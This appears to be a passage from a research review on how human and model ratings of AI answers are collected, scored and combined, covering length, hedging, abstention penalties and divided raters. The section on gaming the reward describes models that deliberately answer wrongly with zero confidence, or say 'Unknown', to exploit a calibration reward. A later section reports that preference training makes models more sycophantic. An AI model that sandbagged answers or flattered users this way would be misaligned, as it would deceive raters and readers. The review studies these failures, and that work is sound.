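| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Uncertainty management | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% |

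Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, though clinicians rarely chose the answer they had scored as less safe. Much more often, they gave both answers the same score and must have chosen on other grounds. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the criteria. A developer who saw only the choices could not identify these cases.

The researchers also tested how well different features predicted the choices, using a measure on which 0 means no better than chance. Harmlessness and accuracy together reached 0.551, length, clarity and completeness reached 0.588, and a model with all the features reached 0.731. Since the first two scores add up to far more than the third, the two groups of features largely overlap. Elhassan and colleagues call the second group "surface" features, but preferring complete answers is partly a matter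 of safety, because an incomplete medical answer can be dangerous.

The link between preference and safety was weaker for whole models than for single answers. Clinicians preferred GPT-OSS-120B to every other model, yet 18.0% of its harmlessness scores were negative, the highest share among the 12 models with published figures. Llama 3.3-70B ranked second to last in preference, and 6.8% of its scores were negative. Across the 12 models, the correlation between preference and the share of negative scores is close to zero. This is probably partly because different models answered different cases, and only some models had to interpret images such as heart tracings. Comparing single answers avoids this problem because both answers respond to the same prompt.

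Elhassan and colleagues propose reversing a clinician's choice whenever the rejected answer scored higher on harmlessness or accuracy, and then recalculating the ranking. According to the table, this would change at most about 6% of the choices. It would not affect pairs with equal scores, where clinicians could still choose an answer because it is longer or more confident.

### Rubrics for length and doubt

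A rubric writer can be more exact by deciding which details add points and which subtract them. Here are two invented rubrics for the Singapore question, one for the expert and one for the novice.

| Criterion | Expert's rubric | Novice's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 5 a.m. | +4 | +4 |
| Says that it is the next day | +2 | +2 |
| Mentions that the hour can change with the season | +3 | −1 |
| Shows the arithmetic | 0 | +4 |
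| Runs past 40 words | −1 | 0 |

The four answers then get these scores:

| Answer | Expert's rubric | Novice's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Short plain | 6 | 6 |
| Short hedged | 9 | 5 |
| Long plain | 5 | 10 |
| Long hedged | 8 | 9 |

Two careful raters with the same rubric would give the same scores, because each criterion concerns something they can find in the text. But one rubric ranks the short hedged answer first and the long plain answer last, while the other swaps them.

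Criteria for expressed uncertainty have to be specific to reduce disagreement among raters. If a rubric only says "hedges appropriately", each rater still has to decide what is appropriate, much like the annotators who had only a short definition of hate speech. The criterion "Mentions that the hour can change with the season" specifies what the answer should be unsure about. An answer that only says "I may be wrong about any of this" doesn't meet that criterion, though a rater might otherwise accept it as a hedge.

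A rubric can also describe the user, so that raters don't each imagine a different one. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed about twice as often when a prompt lacked context. If the missing context caused all the extra disagreement, supplying it would remove about 31% of the disagreements in the cases the researchers compared. But raters should not penalize a model for lacking information that only the raters have. If they learn from the rubric that it is January, but the date isn't in the user's question, a caveat about the season is still reasonable.

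### Points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

When a question has a checkable answer, a project can put a price on doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a chance q of being right, its expected score for answering is

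q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a mistake costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it does better to abstain. At 80% confidence it can expect +0.2 and should answer. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

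| Threshold t | Cost of a mistake | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

If a wrong answer harms a reader three times as much as a right answer helps, the reader should rely on an answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, describes an equivalent scheme that may be easier to understand. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention t. With t = 0.75, a model that is 60% confident has an expected score of 0.6 if it answers and 0.75 if it abstains.

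Researchers had penalized wrong answers before, but usually without stating the penalty in the model's instructions. Kalai and colleagues argue that the instructions should state it, as they did on India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, which deducted points for wrong answers. When the penalty is unstated, a cautious model may score better under one penalty and a bolder model under another, even if both are equally good at predicting their own errors.

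#### What the threshold changes

Most benchmarks in effect set the confidence threshold t at 0. Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten popular benchmarks for the 2025 paper and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allows partial credit.

SimpleQA figures in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the same work, show how much the penalty matters. SimpleQA is a test of short factual questions. The scores are calculated from these rates.

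| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Score with t = 0 | 22 | 24 |
| Score with t = 0.5 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with t = 0.75 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini leads when mistakes are free, but falls behind once t exceeds about 0.04. With t = 0.5, both models do worse than one that answers "I don't know" to everything and scores 0. The test didn't tell either model about a penalty, however. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring in the question, the GPT-5 model overtook o4-mini in accuracy too, presumably because it guessed more once it had been told that guessing was free.

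Scoring can also determine whether developers adopt a safeguard. In the 2026 paper, four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if they judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers for every model but also removed some right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. If, for example, a safeguard changed 60 right and 40 wrong answers into 54 right, 20 wrong and 26 abstentions, accuracy would fall by 6 percentage points, but the score at t = 0.5 would rise from 20 to 34.

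#### Answers that are neither right, wrong nor "I don't know"

Threshold scoring handles abstention but not most other expressions of doubt. A grader has to count "Probably 5 a.m." as an answer, and the "probably" doesn't affect the score. Kalai and colleagues (2025) accept that the three categories are incomplete and say that questions with missing context don't fit their definition of an error.

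The Singapore question has both problems. San Francisco is on daylight saving time for about 34 weeks of the year, so "4 a.m." is right on about 65% of dates. With t = 0.75, a model without the date loses 0.4 points on average by answering "4 a.m.", while "I don't know" scores 0. But the most helpful reply gives both hours and says when each applies, and the grader needs another rule to decide whether that reply is correct.

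A written scale can cover more kinds of answer. UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by a language model, has an honesty scale on which "I don't know" scores 3 out of 5, the same as a confident answer with minor errors. If a confident answer gets 5 when right and 1 when wrong, abstaining scores higher on average when the model is less than 50% confident, so the scale has an unstated threshold of 0.5. If the model would make only minor errors at worst, answering scores at least 3, and the model has no reason to abstain. Raters still have to decide which errors are minor, and they could easily disagree about a slightly wrong drug dose.

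### Training a model to abstain

Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers may not be enough to make it abstain. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and science, and told them that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and were wrong on more than 10%. With a penalty of 100, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question, whereas always abstaining would score 0.

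The researchers therefore added the penalty to training. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. They first trained a separate small model for each value of λ on logic puzzles. Without a penalty, about 15% of the answers were wrong. With λ between 1 and 5, this fell to under 2%, and the models abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. With λ = 20, the model abstained on everything.

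They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics problems. The last three columns are calculated from the reported rates, using three possible penalties for a mistake.

| Penalty in training (λ) | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if a mistake costs 0 | Score if it costs 1 | Score if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none | 88.6 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
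| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 62.9 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

Training with a penalty of 1 per mistake nearly halved the wrong answers and reduced right answers by only one per hundred. A penalty of 10 prevented more mistakes but reduced right answers by about 26 per hundred. Each of the three models scores best when the scoring penalty for a mistake matches the one used in its training.

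### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of abstaining, a model can answer every question and state how likely it is to be right, so that readers can apply their own thresholds. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a method they call RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If c is the stated confidence, the rewards are:

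- right answer: 1 − (1 − c)²
- wrong answer: −c²

The squared terms come from the Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of probability forecasts. A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if it reports 60%, but only 0.27 if it reports 90%. A model that reports its true chance p of being right scores p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

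Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs to make some questions harder to answer with certainty. Then they tested the model on the same kind of question and on six other datasets.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
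|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy compared with the ordinary reward. On the other datasets, the ordinary reward made calibration worse, while RLCR roughly halved the original error. The remaining error of 0.21 is still large, so the model's percentages can't be taken literally on unfamiliar kinds of question. The method also requires answers that a program can check, which rules out much of what people ask chatbots.

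#### How a model can game the reward

If a developer leaves out the 1 point for a right answer and rewards only accurate confidence, a model can get the maximum reward of 0 by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this *confidence reward hacking* in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. A 3-billion-parameter model they trained this way answered 0.03% of easy mathematics problems correctly, compared with 95.4% when the reward was for correctness alone.

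Keeping the point for a right answer but doubling the squared terms creates a smaller loophole. An honest answer then earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. On those questions, the model scores better by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence. The table shows accuracy on a version of HotpotQA.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
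|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR's reward | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR's reward with the squared terms doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

The doubled version eliminated about a sixth of the right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Models that gamed such rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A rater would probably take this for an honest abstention, although the model could have answered some of those questions correctly. The same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero on one mathematics dataset and hardly changed it on another. So the formula shows where a model has an incentive to cheat, but not whether the model will learn to cheat during training.

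Tan and colleagues prove that threshold scoring can produce rewards without this loophole. Suppose a model answers at every threshold below its stated confidence and abstains at every higher one. Averaging its scores over all thresholds gives a reward that the model can't increase by being wrong on purpose. If each threshold t gets a weight of 2(1 − t), the average is exactly RLCR's reward. A developer who uses RLCR therefore avoids choosing a single threshold but still has to weight them all. In the researchers' tests, other weights tended to make models more overconfident or more underconfident.

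### Who sets the standard

A written standard lets people argue about length and expressed uncertainty before rating begins, instead of disagreeing answer by answer. Röttger and colleagues count this as an advantage because anyone can read the guidelines and object to them. But somebody still has to choose which view the guidelines adopt, and may overlook minorities who had no part in writing them. Annotators also use their own judgement where the guidelines have gaps.

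The choice of the threshold t raises the same difficulty. Kalai and colleagues say that the penalty for a mistake would ideally reflect the harm it does, but that this harm varies too much between uses and users for that to be practical. They accept thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary, or even random, as long as the question states them. Stating the threshold makes the grading fair to the models, but it doesn't settle which model a hospital should use, because benchmarks with t = 0.5 and t = 0.9 can rank the same models differently.

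Each user could also set their own threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model to follow whatever penalty the prompt stated, but it responded only weakly, and they concluded that separate models work better. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes an earlier failure of this kind to the training method, GRPO, which subtracts the average reward in a group of answers from each reward and usually divides the result by the group's spread. Suppose two of four answers are wrong and two are abstentions. The abstentions get 0, and the wrong answers get −1 if the threshold t is 0.5 or −9 if it is 0.9. GRPO turns the rewards into −1 and +1 in both cases, so the model can't learn that a mistake is worse at the higher threshold.

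He and colleagues left out the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions their 4-billion-parameter model declined to answer rose from about 19% to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model responded to the threshold, but almost one in five of its answers would still have been wrong for a user who asked for at least 90% accuracy.

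## Rating schemes that keep the disagreement

A project can let raters apply their own standards, store every rating, and decide later how to handle disagreements, instead of setting one standard before rating begins. Röttger and colleagues would call this descriptive annotation. A developer who has every rating can still follow the majority, but can also average the ratings, protect the minority, or give different readers different answers.

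### A reward model with a mean and a variance

Because a reward model with one score per answer can't tell indifferent raters from divided ones, Zhang and colleagues trained one that gives each answer two numbers, a mean μ and a variance σ², which describe a bell curve of the scores that different raters would give. The difference between the scores of answers A and B then follows a bell curve too, with

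mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

The last term allows for raters giving similar scores to similar answers. During training, ρ depends on the share of raters who called the pair a tie.

The next step divides the curve into labelled ranges. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A. The same cut-offs apply to B with the sign reversed. The area under the curve in each range is the predicted share of raters who would pick that label, and training brings the predicted shares closer to the real ones.

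Here are the predictions for two invented pairs. Both have a mean difference of zero, so a standard reward model could not distinguish between them.

| Predicted label | Standard deviation 0.4 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 0% | 23% |
| A slightly better | 11% | 17% |
| Tie | 79% | 20% |
| B slightly better | 11% | 17% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 23% |

To find pairs of answers that divided raters, Zhang and colleagues looked for means that were close together and standard deviations that were large. They compared their model with the one in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which also gave each answer a mean and a variance but learned only from which answer won, without using ties or the strength of each preference. Zhang and colleagues also trained a classification model, which predicts how many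 raters would give each of five scores to an answer.

In the table, accuracy is the share of individual raters' choices that the model predicts correctly. Detection is the chance that the model scores a strongly divided pair as more divisive than a pair that isn't strongly divided, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
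|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance, wins only | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, all labels | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Classification | not tested | not tested | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The new mean-and-variance model detected divided pairs better than the Bradley–Terry model and was just as accurate, but its detection score of 0.615 is modest. About 11% of MultiPref's pairs are strongly divided. If the divisiveness scores for those pairs and for the remaining pairs follow bell curves of equal width, flagging the highest-scoring tenth of all pairs would yield a group in which about 19% are strongly divided and the rest are false alarms.

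The gain over single-score models may also be smaller than it looks. For those models, Zhang and colleagues treated a small gap between two answers' scores as a sign that people disagreed. Nemotron, a ready-made reward model with 70 billion parameters, got 0.400 on MultiPref by this rule. Treating a *large* gap as the sign would have given it 0.600, almost as good as the new model. Perhaps answers that differ greatly, for example in length, tend both to get very different scores and to divide people. A developer would still need several votes per pair to find out whether a small or a large gap is the better sign of disagreement.

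Collecting several human votes per pair is expensive, so Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried to estimate how much the votes would vary without collecting them. They had Llama-3 70B judge each training pair ten times, with some randomness, and calculated a margin from its votes. The margin is 1 if all ten votes agree, 0.4 if they split seven to three, and 0 if they split evenly. In training, a larger margin required the reward model to score the preferred answer further above the other one.

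As a test, three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. On questions with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On questions with one right answer, it stayed at 0.80. The improvement is small, and repeated votes from one model may not vary as a population's votes do. If the model always votes for the longer answer, its ten votes will agree even on pairs where people disagree.

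### Removing divisive prompts

Zhang and colleagues used the classification model to choose which WildBench prompts to propose removing. For each answer, they multiplied the predicted share of raters who would give it the lowest score by the predicted share who would give it the highest. They averaged these products over answers from five leading models, then read the 50 most divisive prompts by this measure.

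For 21 of the 50 prompts, some models had complied with a request and others had refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying answer every time. Eight prompts were underspecified. At least 21 fell into neither group. These may be false alarms or disagreements that the researchers weren't checking for, such as disagreements over length, which the formula is poorly suited to finding. If half of raters score an answer 1 and half score it 5, the formula gives 0.25, but if they score it 2 and 4, it gives zero. It can also give a high value when one rater is harsh and another is lenient, even if they agree on which answer is better.

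Removing such prompts is fairer to models that take the side the judge penalizes, because the ranking then reflects only cases where most people would agree on the winner.

A benchmark that drops divisive prompts no longer tests how models handle unclear or sensitive requests. GPT-4-Turbo would stop losing points for admitting that it couldn't see the picture of an integral, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet could also make up an integral without risking a penalty. People may disagree about a prompt because some of them missed an error, and those prompts are worth keeping for a better-informed rater. A benchmark could instead report divisive prompts separately, with the share of readers on each side.

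Removing divided pairs from training data can also make a preference look stronger than it is. Suppose that 100 pairs each contain a long and a short answer. Raters all prefer the long one in 30 pairs and the short one in 10, and they split evenly on the other 60. Long answers get 60% of all the votes. If the developer drops the divided pairs, long answers get 75% of the remaining votes, and the reward model learns a stronger preference for length than it would from the full set.

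### Choosing one answer for a divided group

A developer who keeps the divided pairs and trains a single model still has to decide which answer it should favour. Suppose two groups of readers are choosing between the short plain answer about Singapore, the long hedged one, and a new answer with one specific caveat: "It is 5 a.m. the next day, or 4 a.m. during daylight saving time in San Francisco." The invented values run from 0 for useless to 1 for ideal.

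| | Short plain | Long hedged | Short with one caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to group A (60% of readers) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Value to group B (40% of readers) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Average value | 0.60 | 0.52 | **0.76** |
| Value to the worse-off group | 0 | 0.2 | **0.7** |
| Readers who rank it first | **60%** | 40% | 0% |
| Borda count | **0.60** | 0.40 | 0.50 |

An answer's *Borda count*, named after a voting rule, is used here to mean the share of readers who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The answer with one caveat gets 40% of the votes against the short plain answer and 60% against the long hedged one, so its Borda count is 0.50.

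The answer with one caveat has the highest average score and the highest score from the worse-off group, although nobody ranks it first. The short plain answer wins under both majority vote and the Borda count. Neither method takes into account that switching to the answer with one caveat would lower group A's score by only 0.2 and raise group B's by 0.7.

Averaging treats one reader's 0.7 as equal to another's, but raters use scales differently. Group B's scores may be further apart only because its members tend to use the whole scale. A developer who trusts the scores will choose the compromise, but the rankings alone give no clear reason to choose it.

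### What ordinary preference training chooses

Developers who train a reward model on choices between answers may not realize that they have already picked a rule for combining conflicting preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the group a rater belongs to. They prove that when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to fit it, and comparisons that cover every pair of answers equally often.

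In the example, the reward model would score the short plain answer about 0.27 above the answer with a caveat, which would score about 0.27 above the long hedged one. If the language model starts out giving all three answers equally often and β = 0.1, training would make it give the short plain answer, which group B finds useless, about 93% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count and the average rank answers in the same order if raters' departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer, as they might when raters are merely careless. Ordinary training therefore handles random errors fairly well, but it goes wrong when particular answers divide raters into opposing groups.

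More votes of the same kind won't fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone. Suppose group B valued the answer with one caveat at 0.1 instead of 0.7. Neither group's ranking of the three answers would change, so every vote would be the same. But that answer's average would fall to 0.52, and the short plain answer would have the highest average. To tell the two cases apart, a project has to record how strongly people feel, with scores or with labels such as "slightly better".

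The Borda count also depends on which other answers raters see. Suppose the example also includes the long plain answer, which group A values at 0.5 and group B at 0.3. Everybody prefers the answer with one caveat to the long plain answer, so the Borda count of the answer with one caveat rises to 0.67. The short plain answer stays at 0.60 and drops to second place, although nobody has changed their mind about either of the top two answers.

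Raters can also exploit the rule. If the members of group B pretended to prefer the answer with one caveat to the long hedged one, the one-caveat answer's Borda count would rise from 0.50 to 0.70 and it would win. Group B would then get an answer worth 0.7 to them instead of one worth nothing. Crowdworkers who rate answers to strangers' questions have little reason to do this, but users who know that their votes shape their own chatbot might do it.

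Developers have reasons both for and against using the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training on their votes removes information that a poorer student badly needs, while the average would keep it. But the researchers also warn that giving extra weight to whoever feels most strongly can be dangerous, because the strongest preferences may be extreme.

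A model of the spread can also be used to subtract a penalty for disagreement from each answer's mean score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this using a dataset that mixes ratings of helpfulness with ratings of harmlessness, and prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25.1% of these prompts, compared with 13.4% for a model that penalized disagreement. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%.

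In the Singapore example, subtracting the standard deviation from the average gives 0.11 for the short plain answer, 0.13 for the long hedged one and 0.71 for the one with a caveat. But this penalty can also favor bland answers. An answer that every reader values at 0.5 would score higher than both the short plain answer and the long hedged one, even though each reader finds one of those two ideal.

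### Training for the worse-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a language model to do as well as possible for whichever group of raters it currently serves worst. To find the groups, they start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. They then retrain each reward model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing. At each step of training the language model, they check which group's reward is lowest and adjust the model to raise it.

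One of their tests directly concerns length. GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters, one that wanted concise answers and one that wanted very informative answers with all the background. The table shows how often each group preferred the trained model's answers to those of the 7-billion-parameter starting model.

| Training | Group that wants concise answers | Group that wants informative answers |
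|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| One reward model, ten concise raters to each informative one | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Max-min | 54.5% | 56.0% |

When the minority group was small, training with a single reward model gave that group worse answers than no training did. Max-min training served both groups. However, the max-min model seems to have learned from groups of equal size, so the first row is the fairer comparison, and it shows gains of only 0.8 and 2 points. The test used 50 prompts, too few to establish differences of that size.

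Chakraborty and colleagues ran a smaller test with GPT-2, in which 80% of simulated raters wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them to be short. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while max-min training produced reviews that were positive and short. A review can easily be both, so the test didn't require a compromise between the groups.

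Finding the groups is also much easier in a simulation. The method assigned every simulated rater to the right group after four rounds, but each rater followed a single written instruction. A PRISM participant's length weight in one half of their conversations barely predicted their weight in the other half, so real raters might end up in groups that mean little. A group could also consist of people who share a mistake, such as forgetting about daylight saving time.

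Max-min can also give too much weight to a small group. Suppose 1% of readers value the answer with one caveat at only 0.1, and all readers value a very long answer at 0.3. Max-min then picks the very long answer, and the average value falls from about 0.75 to 0.30.

### Different answers for different readers

None of these rules does as well as giving each group its favorite answer, which would be worth 1.0 to everybody. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not need to combine preferences at all.

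It is hard to know which answer each person wants. In the example, a wrong guess gives group A an answer worth 0.2 and group B an answer worth nothing. If the system guesses equally well for both groups, it has to be right more than 73% of the time to beat the compromise, which is worth 0.76 on average.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalization on the people whose ratings had been used to train the models. The researchers invited back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries two years later. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was the ordinary Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and another was the same kind of model with a description of the participant in its prompt. The other two were versions of Llama trained on PRISM ratings. The *pooled* version learned from everyone's ratings. The *individual* version also learned a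 code for each participant, equivalent to ten tokens, which it read before each prompt.

| Model | Favourite after the first answer | Final rating compared with ordinary Llama, out of 100 | Difference in what participants would pay per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
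| Individual training | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |

Training on other people's ratings provided about three-quarters of the improvement. Individual training added 1.46 points out of 100. When participants ranked the models after the full conversations, the two trained versions did not differ significantly in how often they came first. This fits the earlier analysis of PRISM, and the same caveat about short rating histories applies.

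Length explains some of these results. Both trained versions' first answers averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for ordinary Llama and 262 for the model with a description in its prompt. Each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being the favourite by 1.57. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the individual version kept a significant lead over ordinary Llama, so length alone doesn't explain its advantage. The pooled version lost more of its lead. The average lengths don't show whether the individual version wrote less for people who like short answers.

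#### Asking readers about length

A system that can't infer how much detail a user wants can ask. Kirk and colleagues' participants found methods that rely on what users deliberately tell a system more acceptable than methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or demographics (74.2 versus 52.5 out of 100). When participants reread what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, so users might not need to change a setting often. But seeing their own words may have encouraged participants to agree.

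*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that adapts to preferences such as "Keep responses brief, skip explanations" from feedback on the user's own device. In a study with 34 people, participants more often preferred the personalized assistant's responses. But the assistant also adapted its timing and how much it did without asking, so the result doesn't show the effect of length alone.

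One setting for length may not be enough, because brevity and depth of explanation are different preferences. In *LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a simulated user gives separate scores, from 1 to 5, for whether the length suits the user and whether the explanation suits what the user already knows. For example, an expert and a novice may both want two sentences about Singapore but need different explanations. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a test of how well reward models follow a user's values and style, includes pairs in which both answers are verbose, so that length can't decide the result.

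Simulated users are a weak substitute for real ones here. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each of their participants, it roughly reproduced the overall ranking of the four models, but it matched people's individual judgements far less well than people matched their own.

A short answer that expands on request avoids the need to predict how much detail each reader wants. The hurried user reads "5 a.m. the next day" and stops, while the novice asks to see the steps. This works for arithmetic, examples and background, because readers know when they want more of them, but it doesn't work for caveats. Someone who has never thought about daylight saving time has no reason to expand the answer, so the short version has to include "or 4 a.m. during daylight saving time".

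### Whether to let readers choose how sure a model sounds

It is mostly safe to let readers decide how long answers should be, because they can see at once when an answer is too long and ask for a change. But if a system learns from someone's ratings that they like plain, certain answers, it may leave out doubts they would have wanted to know about. Since they can't see whether the model's confidence is justified, their ratings will stay high until they discover a mistake.

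Some evidence suggests that training on preferences makes models more sycophantic. In PRISM-X, an LLM judge rated the trained models as more sycophantic than the others, and participants gave sycophantic answers higher ratings even after an adjustment for length. Lamparth and colleagues cite research in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. A personal reward model could learn what each reader already believes and reward the language model for confidently confirming it.

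In PRISM-X, the judge scored each answer on a scale from hedging to committing to a clear position, and this score did not detectably predict participants' ratings. Some participants may have preferred hedging while others preferred clear positions, so that their preferences cancelled out. If so, a model trained for each individual would have a real difference to learn.

People who would let readers choose how much an answer hedges can argue that a developer's default is also a matter of taste. Many hedges are habit or politeness, and a reader who knows that chatbots make mistakes may not want a reminder in every sentence. Readers also know better than the developer how serious a mistake would be for them, and when it wouldn't be serious, they can often do without the warning.

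Opponents can point to readers for whom a mistake would have serious consequences. Readers in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game treated unhedged answers as certain, so somebody who switched off hedges could easily rely on an answer they ought to check. They would have chosen the setting before seeing the question, without knowing which answers would have carried a warning. A mistake may also harm other people, for instance when a doctor or manager acts on the answer.

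Much of the dispute goes away if readers can choose how a model expresses doubt but not how much doubt it reports. One reader can get "probably", another "70%", and a third a coloured mark beside the sentence, all based on the same estimate. Readers can also set their own threshold for abstention, as in the work by He and colleagues. Both settings work only if the model's estimates are roughly right, and neither satisfies a reader who wants no sign of doubt.

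A setting that controls only length can still affect confidence. A ten-word limit leaves room for "It is 5 a.m. the next day" but hardly any for the caveat, and the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested left models overconfident. A developer who offers a brief mode would therefore have to exempt from the limit any caveats that could change what the reader does, and check that the model's stated confidence is as accurate in that mode as in the others.
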